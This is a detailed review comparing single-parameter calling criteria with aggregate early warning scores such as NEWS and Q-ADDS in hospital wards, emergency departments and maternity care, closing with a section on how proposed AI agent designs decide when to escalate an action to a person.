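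A binary score appeals because tired people can use it. Nurses who add up NEWS on paper make mistakes, and they make more at higher scores, where mistakes matter most. The study couldn't show whether simpler arithmetic would prevent enough errors to justify the extra calls, because a computer calculated both versions. Where a computer already does the adding, Jarvis and colleagues think the binary version would create more work with no benefit. The hospital was using NEWS during the study, so successful treatment of the patients it flagged may make full NEWS look a little less accurate than it is.

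### Q-ADDS sets a higher bar for one sign

Under Q-ADDS, a single sign triggers an emergency call only at an extreme value, which was Jarvis and colleagues' main suggestion. As on the ADDS chart, the emergency team comes at a total of 8 or for any single reading in the purple zone, and a senior ward doctor comes at 6 or 7. A less senior doctor comes at 4 or 5. Q-ADDS also scores how much oxygen a patient needs, whereas NEWS scores only whether the patient is on it.

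The purple zone is meant to catch patients with a single extreme reading and to work even when some measurements are missing. Campbell and colleagues tested a version that Queensland planned to introduce. The table compares its emergency trigger with those of the other three tools and includes two measures relevant to how the triggers would affect a hospital.

| Emergency trigger | Observation sets that trigger | Sensitivity | Admissions that ever trigger | Typical warning before the outcome |
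|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-ADDS, 8 or more or one purple value | 1.4% | 14% | 10% | 20 hours |
| NEWS, 7 or more | 3.5% | 24% | 19% | 36 hours |
| Between the Flags, red zone | 4.1% | 19% | 27% | 36 hours |
| eCART, 97 or more | 3.4% | 29% | 15% | 35 hours |

Between the Flags sends an emergency team to 27% of all admissions at some point, and Q-ADDS to 10%, but Q-ADDS is less sensitive and gives 16 hours less warning. Campbell and colleagues argue that the shorter warning is acceptable, because critical care staff may have little to offer more than 12 to 24 hours before a crisis, and because a senior ward doctor should already have come. Q-ADDS calls that doctor at a total of 6, which typically gives 31 hours of warning and happens in 20% of admissions. A database can't show whether the doctor does as much good as an emergency team. Clinical Excellence Queensland, which paid for the analysis,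 is part of the health system that uses Q-ADDS, though the sensitivity results don't favor the chart.

The study's most useful result for designing a combination system concerns the limit for systolic blood pressure. Low blood pressure triggers about 30% of all emergency calls, according to earlier work that Campbell and colleagues cite. In most of those calls it is the only abnormality, and fewer than 4% lead to intensive care or to treatment that the ward could not have given. The researchers therefore compared two limits, under 90 and under 80, and kept the rest of the system the same.

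| Emergency limit for systolic pressure | Admissions with an emergency alert | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| under 90 mmHg | 18% | 17% |
| under 80 mmHg | 10% | 14% |

Moving the limit by 10 mmHg cut emergency alerts by about 45%. Sensitivity fell by 3 percentage points, so the system missed roughly one in six of the observations it had previously caught before a bad outcome. Campbell and colleagues play down this loss because the negative predictive value (the share of non-triggering observations not followed by a bad outcome) stayed at 99.0%, but a system that never triggered would also have a value of nearly 99%, since only about 1.2% of observations preceded a bad outcome.

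The trade still looks good for most hospitals. A patient whose blood pressure is between 80 and 90 can still get an emergency call if other signs raise the total to 8 or a nurse is worried. Patient B, at 85 with everything else normal, would no longer get an emergency call for blood pressure alone unless it fell below 80.

In the same experiment with breathing rate, by contrast, raising the emergency limit from 30 breaths a minute to 36 made no difference to sensitivity or predictive value, possibly because people who breathe that fast usually have other abnormal signs, so their total reaches 8 anyway. If so, a designer needs to take the most care with single-value limits for signs that are often abnormal on their own, such as blood pressure, because the limit then determines who gets a call.

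## Studies in emergency departments, maternity wards and single hospitals

Single-parameter criteria should do best where patients often have one thing badly wrong, such as a drug overdose, a dangerous heart rhythm or heavy bleeding after a birth. Several studies from such settings report that these criteria did as well as an aggregate score, or better, but most of the studies have flaws that favour the criteria. Even so, the emergency department studies suggest that aggregate scores tend to miss a particular group of patients, and the maternity studies suggest that setting the right limits for each sign can matter more than how the signs are combined.

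### One failing organ

Engebretsen, Bogstrand and colleagues (2020), in *NEWS2 versus a single-parameter system to identify critically ill medical patients*, studied 1,586 adult medical patients in the two most urgent categories at an Oslo emergency department. The hospital already used its own single-parameter criteria to call a team to a resuscitation room. Some of the limits are far more extreme than those on a typical MET list, such as a breathing rate over 40 or an oxygen saturation under 85%. The limits for pulse (over 130) and systolic pressure (under 90) are more ordinary.

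The three outcomes were death in hospital or within 30 days, admission to intensive care, and critical care given in the department, such as putting in a breathing tube or giving drugs to raise blood pressure. Both rules in this table are on-off, so their AUROCs can be compared.

| Outcome | AUROC, NEWS2 of 7 or more | AUROC, hospital's list | Adjusted odds ratio, NEWS2 of 7 or more | Adjusted odds ratio, hospital's list |
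|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.624 | 0.568 | 1.64 (1.01–2.67) | 1.69 (1.05–2.71) |
| Intensive care admission | 0.651 | 0.651 | 1.99 (1.52–2.60) | 1.84 (1.41–2.40) |
| Critical care in the department | 0.680 | 0.685 | 2.26 (1.72–2.96) | 3.27 (2.49–4.29) |

Only the AUROC difference for death is statistically significant, and it favours NEWS2. The list's best result is its association with critical care in the department, which is the outcome closest in time to the decision.

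Engebretsen and colleagues suggest that many of these patients had trouble in a single organ, which limits how many points they can score. Someone unconscious after an overdose gets 3 points for consciousness and perhaps none for anything else, but may need a breathing tube at once. A pulse of 160 from an abnormal rhythm also scores only 3. Of the 222 Oslo patients who came in with poisoning, 2 died. Among all the Oslo patients, those who died had a median age of 83 and a median NEWS2 of 9. So the patients who need treatment within ten minutes are often different from those who will die within a month, and a total score is better suited to finding the second group.

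The explanation is plausible, but the study supports it only weakly. Before adjustment, the list's odds ratio for critical care was 5.65, slightly below the 5.75 for a NEWS2 of 5 or more. The list's odds ratio was higher only after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, other illnesses and whether the team had attended, and their test suggests that this adjusted model fits the data poorly. The published figures imply that the list caught about 54% of the patients who received critical care, with a specificity of 83%. NEWS2 at a threshold of 7 caught about 64%, but with a lower specificity of 72%, so neither is clearly better.

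The way patients entered the study is a bigger problem. Patients got the team based on the hospital's criteria, symptoms and staff concern, and a team standing ready to give critical care will probably give more of it. Adjusting for the team's presence may not fully remove this effect. The records also covered nearly all patients in the top category but only every fifth admitted patient in the second. Patients like A, with several mild abnormalities and no extreme one, would mostly have been in the second category, so the sample has too few of them. The study also left out 1,134 of the 2,720 eligible patients, mostly because a measurement was missing, although a list could still have been used on many of them.

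Engebretsen and colleagues would keep the list and consider adding a NEWS2 of 5 or more as a second trigger, because that threshold had the strongest link to intensive care admission. This would turn the hospital's rule into a combination system.

### Urgent treatment at a low score

The Oslo data show who received critical care, which isn't quite the same as who needed it. In *Accuracy of the National Early Warning Score version 2 (NEWS2)*, Goodacre, Sutton and colleagues (2025) had emergency specialists judge need directly. The researchers randomly sampled adults who attended the emergency department in Sheffield in 2022 and had a NEWS2 on record. Specialists read the notes of everyone in the sample who might have needed urgent treatment and decided who had needed any of 34 agreed interventions, whether or not they received it. A patient saved by prompt treatment therefore doesn't count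 as a false alarm. Of 3,990 patients, 164 needed time-critical treatment.

| Rule | Patients flagged | Patients needing treatment, caught | Missed | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total of 7 or more | 159 | 62 | 102 | 39.0% |
| Total of 5 or more | 330 | 85 | 79 | 25.8% |
| Total of 7 or more, or any single 3 | 468 | 88 | 76 | 18.8% |
| Total of 5 or more, or any single 3 | 526 | 98 | 66 | 18.6% |

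A threshold of 5 misses almost half of the patients who need urgent treatment. Adding the single-3 rule to it flags 196 more patients, of whom 13, or one in 15, need urgent treatment. These extra patients are 1.6 times as likely as the average attender to need it, which is slightly better than the 1.2 on Portsmouth's wards, but the rule is still an inefficient way to find them. If a hospital uses a threshold of 7, lowering it to 5 finds 23 more patients who need urgent treatment and flags 171 more people, while adding the single-3 rule instead finds 26 more but flags 309 more people.

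Of the 45 patients who needed emergency surgery, antibiotics for an open fracture, an insulin infusion or the straightening of a limb at risk, 37 scored 4 or less on NEWS2 and so were missed. A broken bone sticking through the skin may not change the vital signs at all, and if it doesn't, no way of combining them will detect it. NEWS2 did much better with infections that were damaging organs, which tend to disturb several vital signs at once. Only 14 of those 66 patients had a low score.

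The Sheffield results give some support to the single-organ explanation too. All three patients who needed treatment for a life-threatening heart rhythm scored 4 or less on NEWS2, as did five of the seven who needed an antidote for poisoning. But these numbers are tiny, and 9 of the 11 patients who needed help with their airway scored 5 or more. Goodacre and colleagues conclude that staff shouldn't rely too heavily on the score, and cite a coroner who found in 2024 that over-reliance on NEWS2 in an emergency department had contributed to a death.

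The study didn't test a separate list of extreme values, so it can't show whether Oslo's criteria would have done better in Sheffield. It does suggest that a list has a practical advantage, because a hospital can add "open fracture" to it without working out how many points that is worth. The hospital could also add it to a score, but would have to give it enough points to reach the trigger by itself.

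### "One severe or two mild" is a sum

Many maternity wards use a rule that looks like a compromise between the two designs. Staff call for help if one sign is severely abnormal or two are mildly abnormal. The Maternal Early Warning Trigger (MEWT) and a common version of the Modified Early Obstetric Warning System (MEOWS) both work this way. That version of MEOWS uses red for severe and yellow for mild.

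The rule is an aggregate score with very few points. A mild abnormality scores 1, a severe one scores 2, and a total of 2 triggers a call. Gerry, Bedford and colleagues (2024), in *Development of a national maternity early warning score*, used exactly this form for England's new national score, in which six vital signs each score 0, 1 or 2.

Unlike in NEWS, one severe sign earns enough points to reach the trigger by itself, so the score needs no separate rule for a single extreme value. Because the scale is so coarse, any two mild abnormalities count the same as one severe one, however much their risks differ.

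### Limits that fit the patients

Arnolds, Carey and colleagues (2022), in *Comparison of early warning scores for predicting clinical deterioration and infection*, tested all three kinds of rule on 19,611 maternity patients at the University of Chicago. The outcome was death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. The maternal early warning criteria (MEWC) in the table are a plain single-parameter list.

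| Tool | Trigger | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEWC | any one value | 53% | 89% |
| MEOWS | one severe or two mild | 61% | 87% |
| MEWT | one severe or two mild | 31% | 98% |
| NEWS | total of 4 or more | 43% | 92% |
| NEWS | total of 5 or more | 34% | about 97% |
| eCART | 0.006 or more | 41% | 97% |

MEOWS and MEWT combine signs in the same way but set different limits, so one catches twice as many of the observations that preceded a bad outcome, while the other raises far fewer false alarms. When Arnolds and colleagues plotted sensitivity against the share of observations flagged, the three maternity tools as a group did better than NEWS. In this setting, a plain list of criteria made for maternity patients could compete with a general score, and probably beat it.

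The vital signs in the study help explain why. Among observations with no bad outcome after them, a quarter of pulse readings were 94 or higher and a quarter of systolic pressures were 107 or lower. NEWS gives points for readings in both ranges. The women who deteriorated tended to have higher blood pressure than the others, and 28% of them had a hypertensive disorder, compared with 6% of the other women. NEWS gives no points for high systolic pressure until it reaches 220. It therefore gives points to many healthy new mothers but none for most high blood pressure, one of the main dangers they face. Breathing rate alone had the same AUROC as the whole of NEWS (0.72), and pulse alone predicted infection better than any of the scores, including eCART.

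These results rest on 43 women, three of whom died. The published confidence intervals look narrow because each woman contributed many observations. If each woman were counted once, a sensitivity of 53% would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way, which is at least as large as the gap between MEWC and NEWS at 4. The records also lacked the subjective items in the maternity tools, such as a nurse's unease or a persistent headache in a woman with pre-eclampsia (a dangerous form of high blood pressure in pregnancy). Their absence may make these tools look worse than they are.

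In a smaller study, the combining rule is closer to constant because both tools are summed scores. Pezdirc, Stopar Pintarič and Lučovnik (2024), in *Obstetric-specific compared to general early warning system*, compared an obstetric score with their hospital's general one in 723 women who had just given birth in Ljubljana. Severe complications occurred in 24 women, more than half of them from high blood pressure. With both scores set to a specificity of 99%, the obstetric score caught 14 of the severe cases (58%) and the general one caught 2 (8%). The obstetric score gives 3 points for a systolic pressure above 160, while the general score gives none until it passes 200. The obstetric score also includes extra items, such as pain and oxygen saturation, so the different limits may not explain the whole difference in detection.

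A score's limits affect workload just as much. Gerry's group set the limits for a new maternity score from measurements of about 1,000 healthy pregnant women. A reading in the most extreme 5% at either end scores 1 point, and one in the most extreme 1% scores 2, with slightly different cut-offs for oxygen. The Scottish and Irish maternity scores have a similar design and the same trigger of 2, but their limits come from other sources. Among healthy women between 18 and 40 weeks of pregnancy, the new score triggered on 18% of observations, the Scottish one on 32% and the Irish one on 38%. After the birth, when the pulse slows, the new score's rate rose to 30%, and lowering the pulse limits brought it back to 18%. Because the women were healthy, all or nearly all of these triggers were false alarms. The study had too few ill women to test whether the score finds those who deteriorate.

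Adapting a tool to pregnancy doesn't always make it more accurate. In *Early warning systems for identifying severe maternal outcomes*, Chimwaza, Hunt and colleagues (2024) applied 21 tools to 2,560 women with infections in 46 countries. The maternity version of SIRS, a set of criteria for inflammation throughout the body, had a sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 27%, compared with 63% and 65% for the ordinary version, so it mostly just flags more women. An obstetric version of another sepsis score, qSOFA, did improve on both measures. These comparisons are rough because about half the women had no recorded temperature or consciousness level, and the researchers could test each tool only on women with complete data for it. They concluded that no tool was accurate enough to use alone.

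A maternity list may also fail in practice. Ibáñez-Lorente, Casans-Francés and colleagues (2021), in *Implementation of a maternal early warning system during early postpartum*, introduced a single-parameter list at a Madrid hospital for the first two hours after birth and followed 1,166 women. Staff raised the alarm for 75 of them, including only 11 of the 39 women who had what the study called a potentially fatal disorder, meaning critical care, surgery within two hours or a stay of more than a week. Fifteen women had emergency surgery, 14 of them for uncontrolled bleeding. Staff raised the alarm for only 3 of the 15, although bleeding of more than 500 ml was on the list. Ibáñez-Lorente and colleagues suspect that midwives reported obstetric problems selectively, in which case better limits wouldn't have helped much.

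MEWT was the least sensitive of the maternity tools in Chicago, but the review *Modified early obstetric warning scores* reports that severe complications fell after six American sites introduced it. The tool came with instructions for assessing and treating the four main causes of harm, and those instructions may have reduced complications more than the trigger did.

### What a sample of calls can show

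Gazmuri and colleagues make the boldest claim for single signs, concluding that their list of 14 outperformed NEWS. At the federal hospital in North Chicago where Gazmuri works, any one of these signs brings an intensive care nurse and a junior doctor within ten minutes. The researchers reviewed 182 such calls from 2022 and 2023. Of the patients, 122 (67%) moved to a higher level of care, but only 10 (5.5%) had a NEWS of 7 or more, by the researchers' calculation.

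The sample can't support that conclusion, because it includes only patients who met a criterion on the list. Calculating the list's sensitivity would require the number of patients who deteriorated without a call, and calculating its specificity would require the number who stayed well without one. The study has neither figure for the list or for NEWS. It also leaves out anyone with a high NEWS total and no sign on the list. If the researchers had collected only calls made at a NEWS of 7 or more, some patients would have met no single criterion, and the list would have looked like the system that misses people.

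The 5.5% figure is itself doubtful. Gazmuri and colleagues gave NEWS points only for the sign or signs that prompted the call. One sign can earn at most 3 points, or 5 for low saturation together with oxygen treatment. Staff cited just one sign in 137 of the 182 calls, so those patients could not reach 7 however abnormal their other signs were. The researchers describe their scoring as generous to NEWS because they gave the maximum for each triggering sign, but leaving out the other signs probably lowered the scores by much more than this raised them.

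Their better argument is that 47% of the 245 signs behind the calls have no equivalent in NEWS. These include laboured breathing and "condition of concern", the second most common reason for a call. This supports monitoring more signs, however a hospital combines them. The figure also exaggerates the difference in practice, because hospitals that use NEWS also let worried staff call for help.

The other results are hard to interpret. Of the 122 patients who moved, 57 went to the emergency department, mostly from the nursing home, and such a move is weak evidence of severe illness. The hospital had three cardiac arrests in 3,554 admissions, or 0.8 per 1,000, compared with 1.4 to 11.8 at other veterans' hospitals. With only three events, the true rate could be from about 0.2 to 2.5. The study also has no earlier period for comparison, so it can't show whether the list reduced cardiac arrests.

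Starting from emergency calls also makes it hard to judge which system gives the earlier warning. Researchers in Canberra set out to compare MEWS with Between the Flags by checking whether each would have prompted a ward review in the 24 hours before a MET call. This can show which system would have alerted first for those patients, but a system that alerts constantly will nearly always alert early. Yellow-zone values are so common on ordinary wards that finding one in the day before a call would not be surprising. A fair test of timeliness also has to count the alerts for patients who never needed the emergency team.

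A sample of calls can show whether calls triggered by one sign have different outcomes from calls triggered by several. *Evaluation of calling criteria for the rapid response system* (2021) reports on 262 calls over six months in an Australian acute medical unit that used a combination system.

| | Called for one sign | Called for several signs |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | 168 | 94 |
| Patient stayed on the ward | 88.7% | 71.3% |
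| Patient died or moved to palliative care | 4.2% | 16% |

The adjusted odds of a bad outcome were about three times as high for the patients with several abnormal signs (95% interval 1.6 to 6.0). This agrees with the Portsmouth finding that the total score matters more than a score of 3 on any single sign. Transfers to higher care also depend heavily on the hospital. In North Chicago only 32% of patients stayed where they were after a call, compared with 89% after the Australian single-sign calls.

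The single-sign calls were less serious on average, but there were more of them. Judging by the percentages, they were made for about 19 of the 46 patients who died, moved to palliative care or left for intensive care or surgery. Dropping the single triggers would eliminate almost two-thirds of the team's calls, but the hospital would need another way to reach those 19 patients. The audit therefore suggests research into a different response for selected single signs. Low blood pressure, the most common trigger, is the obvious place to start.

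## Bedside experiments and hospital trials

Database comparisons apply every rule perfectly to readings already taken. On a ward, a nurse has to count the breaths, look up the points, add them up and call for help. A list of single-parameter criteria involves less of this work than an aggregate score, so it might lose less accuracy in practice. Experiments with staff partly support this, but hospital trials suggest that failures to call for help matter more than arithmetic errors.

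### Four people examine the same patients

Two people who use the same rule on the same patient should reach the same answer. *Evaluation of outreach services in critical care*, by Rowan, Adam and colleagues, describes a test of this at a district hospital in North Wales. A senior doctor, a junior doctor, a registered nurse and a student nurse examined the same ward patients in turn, without seeing each other's results. Each applied a MET list, MEWS with a trigger of 3, and ASSIST, a shorter score that uses four vital signs and the patient's age, with a trigger of 4.

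| Rule | Sets of observations that triggered | All four agreed whether to trigger | All four agreed on the total | Kappa for the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MET list | 2.6% | 77.5% | – | −0.03 |
| ASSIST | 4.5% | 75.7% | 36.9% | 0.20 |
| MEWS | 14.2% | 55.9% | 15.3% | 0.18 |

Some patients missed one of the four examinations, so the agreement rate could not have reached 100%. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

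The raters agreed on whether to call far more often than on the total, because two different totals can both be above the trigger. They agreed most often under the list, the simplest rule, but it fired on only 11 of 424 sets of observations, so they were mostly agreeing not to call. Four people who called at random, each at the rates in the table, would all agree on about 90% of patients under the list, 83% under ASSIST and 54% under MEWS. The list's kappa is slightly below zero, which means that when one rater called for a patient, the others almost never did. One rater made five of the 11 calls because they were worried, and the senior doctor made none.

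Because the patients had to be well enough to consent, few had the extreme readings that a list of calling criteria is meant to catch. The experiment therefore can't show whether staff would agree about someone with a pulse of 150.

The error rates are better evidence for simple rules. Staff misapplied the list in 2.4% of sets, MEWS in 17.9% and ASSIST in 18.9%. Even the senior doctor got about one MEWS total in seven wrong. Most of the wrong totals were too low, which is dangerous because a low score can hide a patient's need for help. When the researchers recalculated the totals, agreement on the MEWS trigger rose from a kappa of 0.18 to 0.37.

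That is still only fair agreement, because the raters had also counted different pulse and breathing rates. Some of those differences were probably real, since a patient's pulse changes between examinations. When the same person examined a patient four times at 15-minute intervals, the kappa for the MEWS trigger was 0.64.

### Errors on working wards

The error rate in ordinary use is similar. Kolic, Crane and colleagues tracked 370 patients through their first 24 hours on an acute medical ward in London for *Factors affecting response to National Early Warning Score (NEWS)* (2015). Staff had miscalculated the NEWS total for 70 of them (18.9%). Difonzo's review of 31 studies, *Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems* (2019), adds that these errors were more frequent at higher scores. O'Connell, Flabouris and Thompson (2019), who reviewed hospital observation charts, also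 consider aggregate scores more prone to error than single-parameter systems.

About a quarter of the London patients did not get the response their score required, and the response got worse as the score rose. This may be partly because high scores require a more demanding response.

Average error rates understate the problem, because most ward patients are well and their totals are easy to work out. On a surgical ward in Oxford where nurses used a paper score, about 17% of complete sets of observations contained a scoring error. But among all sets that should have raised an alert, a third had no alerting score written down. Errors were most common just as a patient became unstable. Nurses got 3% of totals wrong within a run of zero scores, but 55% wrong when the run ended.

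Some of these errors may have been good judgement. When a nurse on the Oxford ward mistakenly recorded a total too low to trigger an alert, the next set of observations was below the trigger 73% of the time, compared with 46% after a correctly scored alert. The nurses seem to have noticed something about these patients that the score left out. A computer that corrected every total would erase that information, unless nurses had another way to record it.

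### Experiments with chart design

Looking up the points seems to cause more errors than adding them. Christofidis (2015), in *Resolving contentious hospital observation chart design decisions using a behavioural experimental approach*, trained 47 psychology students to use three versions of the ADDS chart. Each student calculated 162 totals while standing beside a mannequin in a hospital bed. Two versions had rows for recording the points for each vital sign. The third had none, so the students had to keep a running total in their heads. The error rates below are approximate because they are calculated from the published differences.

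| Rows for each sign's points | Wrong totals | Extra time per total |
|---|---|---|
| none | 4% | – |
| under each vital sign | 6.5% | 6.4 seconds |
| grouped at the bottom of the chart | 7% | 7.7 seconds |

Christofidis had expected the grouped rows to produce the fewest errors, and the original ADDS chart used them for that reason. *Less is more* (Christofidis, Hill and colleagues, 2015), the journal version of the experiment, reports that on both charts with rows, wrong scores for vital signs affected more totals than faulty addition did. This supports binary scores on paper charts, since the user only has to decide whether each sign is normal.

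On all three charts, students took longer and made more mistakes when the patient was sicker. So scoring takes longest when there is the least time to spare. The experiment can't show how much time a list would save, because nobody used one. The students also worked in a quiet room after passing a test on the rules, which may be why they made fewer errors than the London staff.

Other experiments have tested whether people notice an abnormal reading at all. In *Supporting the detection of patient deterioration* (Preece, Hill and colleagues, 2012), 45 doctors and nurses and 46 novices viewed six observation charts and had to identify any abnormal observations. *Recording patient data on six observation charts* (Horswill, Preece and colleagues, 2010) reports error rates for a six-chart experiment of this kind, ranging from 9.8% on one version of the ADDS chart to 32.6% on the worst chart. Guessing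 would give an error rate of 50%.

One of the six charts used single-parameter criteria and another used a multiple-parameter system, but they differed in layout too, so the results can't show which type of trigger is better. The researchers had also designed the ADDS chart themselves. Horswill and colleagues then had people copy vital signs onto the same charts in a dim, noisy simulated ward. The simplest charts did best, but even the worst chart had an error rate of only 2.3%, so a chart that is slightly harder to fill in can be worth using if it makes deterioration easier to see.

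In *Observation chart design features affect the detection of patient deterioration*, Christofidis, Hill and colleagues (2016) tested some of these features separately with 205 novices. Plotting readings as dots and building the scoring system's colours into the chart made people faster whether or not the chart showed scores, but reduced errors only when the chart showed no scores. Perhaps a written score already draws attention to the abnormal sign, so good graphics help less.

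### What a computer fixes

Software that takes vital signs from the patient's record prevents errors in looking up and adding points, but it can't supply readings that nobody took. It also removes most of the single-parameter list's advantage in simplicity, since a computer applies either rule equally well.

*Implementation of an Electronic National Early Warning System to Decrease Clinical Deterioration* (Wu, Kuo and colleagues, 2021) describes how a 1,500-bed hospital in Taichung, Taiwan, handled missing readings. Its system recalculated every patient's NEWS each hour. It used the last reading if there was no new one, and assumed the patient was alert if nobody had recorded a coma score. A drowsy patient whom nobody has assessed therefore gets 0 points for consciousness instead of 3, and the total looks complete.

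Such gaps are common, and they tend to occur when a reading would be most useful. One study in Difonzo's review found that 77% of patients who had a serious adverse event were missing at least one vital sign. Staff record breathing rate least often, and several of the studies found it in only 14–17% of records. On the Oxford ward, 15.1% of incomplete sets of observations contained readings that should have raised an alert, compared with 7.6% of complete sets. Neither design will flag a patient whose only extreme sign is a breathing rate that nobody counted.

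Automatic scoring can also produce more alerts than doctors will read. A hospital in Taichung would have sent about 178 text messages a day, in two batches, if it had sent one for every patient with a NEWS of 7 or more. It sent a message only if the score had also risen over the previous 12 hours, which cut the number to about 53 a day.

### The MERIT trial

The evidence above does not show whether patients do better. *Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system* (MERIT study investigators, 2005) reports a trial in 23 Australian hospitals. Twelve were randomly assigned to introduce an emergency team with single-parameter calling criteria, and eleven carried on as before. After four months of staff training, the researchers counted calls and bad outcomes for six months.

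| Per 1,000 admissions | Hospitals with the new team | Control hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to an emergency or cardiac arrest team | 8.7 | 3.1 |
| Cardiac arrests | 1.31 | 1.64 |
| Unplanned intensive care admissions | 4.19 | 4.68 |
| Unexpected deaths | 1.06 | 1.18 |
| Patients with any of these three outcomes | 5.31 | 5.86 |

Calls nearly tripled, but none of the differences in outcome was statistically significant. *Six year audit of cardiac arrests and medical emergency team calls* lists the trial investigators' explanations. The team may not work, the hospitals may have introduced it badly, or the trial may have been too short or too small. Cardiac arrest teams in the control hospitals also often acted as emergency teams.

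Poor use of the team is a likely explanation for the trial's result. *Do medical emergency teams improve the outcomes*, a commentary on the trial, notes that staff referred only a minority of the patients who met the criteria. According to Difonzo, staff called the team for only 30% of the patients who met a criterion before an intensive care admission. For some patients, staff first recorded a criterion less than 15 minutes before the event, which left little time to help.

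A later analysis of the trial's data, *The relationship between early emergency team calls and serious adverse events*, found fewer adverse events where a larger share of calls came early. Part of this link comes from how the researchers defined an early call, so it is weaker evidence for the team than it seems. They counted a call as early if it was not associated with a cardiac arrest or a death, so a hospital with many arrests will tend to have a lower share of early calls even if the team makes no difference.

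### Hospitals that introduced a score

Wu and colleagues reported better results in Taichung after the introduction of an electronic NEWS. They compared the first five months, when the system was running but staff had not been trained to use it, with the last four, when doctors got text messages and nurses checked the scores every shift.

| Share of hospital stays | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
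| Any adverse event | 6.06% | 5.51% |
| Resuscitation on the ward | 0.52% | 0.34% |
| Unplanned transfer to intensive care | 3.63% | 3.49% |

Deaths also fell, but not significantly. The fall in resuscitations is the most convincing result, although earlier warning can produce it either by helping a doctor prevent the cardiac arrest or by giving the doctor time to agree with a dying patient that resuscitation would be wrong. Wu and colleagues mention palliative care as one use of the extra time. The fall in transfers is small enough to be due to chance if only these two periods are compared.

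The Taichung study had no control group, and MERIT shows why one matters. Across MERIT's two groups of hospitals, cardiac arrests fell by about 30% during the trial, from 2.08 to 1.47 per 1,000 admissions, close to the 35% drop in resuscitations in Taichung. Unexpected deaths fell from 1.63 to 1.11 per 1,000. Researchers running a before-and-after study in one of these hospitals could easily have credited the new team with an improvement that was also happening elsewhere. The same caution applies to the clinical studies that Christofidis cites, which link the ADDS chart to a 45% fall in cardiac arrests.

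Other hospitals have seen no benefit. Wu and colleagues cite a study by Bedoya's group in which nurses generally ignored NEWS alerts and the score had no appreciable effect on outcomes. The 2021 Cochrane review of early warning and rapid response systems found little or no difference in mortality. Difonzo, by contrast, cites earlier meta-analyses in which such systems substantially reduced cardiac arrests and hospital deaths. The Cochrane conclusion is safer, because the MERIT control hospitals may have improved considerably without a new team.

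Bispebjerg University Hospital in Copenhagen could have provided a more useful comparison, because it already had an emergency team when it replaced its single-parameter criteria with a score based on NEWS in May 2012. Sørensen and Petersen (2015), in *Performance of the efferent limb of a rapid response system*, followed up 253 of the team's calls, all made after the change, so their study can't show whether the new trigger helped.

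A day after the team was called, 133 of the patients were alive on the ward with no new limits on their treatment. Of these, 58 still had a score of 7 or more, the level at which the hospital advises calling it. Some of them may have been improving slowly or had long-standing illnesses, but Sørensen and Petersen think that many needed a higher level of care.

### Why a better trigger may save no one

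A trigger helps a patient only if staff take the readings, someone makes the call, and the responders can do something useful. Difonzo's review found that calls were late or never made for 21% to 57% of patients who met the criteria. In one of the studies, 30-day mortality was 62% after a late call and 42% after a prompt one. Late calls may not have caused all of that difference, since patients whose decline is hard to recognise may also be harder to treat.

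Staff who don't call usually have a reason. In another study, about half of the missed calls happened because staff at the bedside believed they had the situation under control. In a survey, 72% of nurses said they would ring the ward doctor before the emergency team. Rowan and colleagues, whose project included 115 interviews in English hospitals, heard that junior doctors often didn't pass messages on because they were afraid to disturb a consultant. One outreach nurse described a patient who ended up in intensive care despite a long period of high scores and repeated visits from doctors. Some experienced nurses never filled in the score, because they trusted their own judgement.

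More measurement doesn't solve this by itself. Difonzo describes a study in which wards with automated monitors had complete vital signs for 96% of patients, compared with 74% on ordinary wards. Yet among patients who had a serious event, failures to call despite a recorded criterion were more common on the monitored wards (81% against 53%). Better records may explain part of that gap, since a missed call counts as a failure only if the abnormal reading was recorded.

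A better trigger can achieve little when few triggers lead to a call, as a rough calculation shows. The calculation uses the Portsmouth sensitivities of 42% for a list and 56% for a score, and assumes that the response prevents harm in half of the patients it reaches.

| Trigger | Share of triggers that lead to a call | Bad outcomes with a call beforehand | Bad outcomes prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
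| List | 30% | 13% | 6% |
| Score | 30% | 17% | 8% |
| List | 60% | 25% | 13% |

Switching from the list to the score prevents another 2% of bad outcomes, while getting staff to call twice as often with the same list prevents another 6%. The score's advantage grows as more of its triggers lead to a call, so a hospital has more reason to switch once its staff call reliably.

Neither MERIT nor the studies in Taichung and Copenhagen randomised single-parameter criteria against an aggregate score, and a trial that did so would have to be very large. At the rate of bad outcomes in MERIT's control hospitals, switching from the criteria to the score in this calculation would prevent about one event in every 8,000 admissions. The difference between MERIT's two groups was more than four times as large and was still not statistically significant.

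## How current AI agent systems decide when to ask a person

AI agents usually run on a large language model and take actions such as editing files, sending messages or spending money. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for, and the agent escalates when it stops to consult that principal or someone the principal has appointed. The designs published in 2026 combine reasons for asking in much the same ways as hospital rules do, but few come with evidence of how well they work.

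### Any one reason is enough

Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, proposes an OR rule:

escalate if confidence is below a minimum, or the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a budget.

An agent that is 99% sure must still ask before it deletes a database. The rule is a proposal, not a tested design.

Liang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *A2H*, propose a similar rule as part of a protocol for reaching people through Slack, email and other channels. The agent contacts someone if any of these is true:

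- its confidence in the next action, P(action | current state), is below a threshold ε
- the action is on a list of irreversible ones, such as transferring funds
- it is going round in a loop or has used up its allowance of reasoning steps

Liang and colleagues offer one simulated case as evidence. An agent repairing a memory leak finds two configuration files and can't tell which is live. Its confidence falls below 0.8, so it asks an engineer. It then has to restart the production system, which is on the list of actions that always require asking, so it asks again, whatever its confidence. Liang and colleagues don't measure how often the triggers fire or how many mistakes they prevent.

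This design checks the chance of a mistake and its seriousness separately, although the expected loss is the product of the two. Suppose an agent asks when it is less than 80% sure, and a review costs 1 unit. If the agent is 82% sure of a reversible change, and a mistake would cost 50 units to fix, it doesn't ask, even though the expected loss is 9 units. If it is 70% sure of a change where a mistake would cost 1 unit, it asks, even though the expected loss is only 0.3 units.

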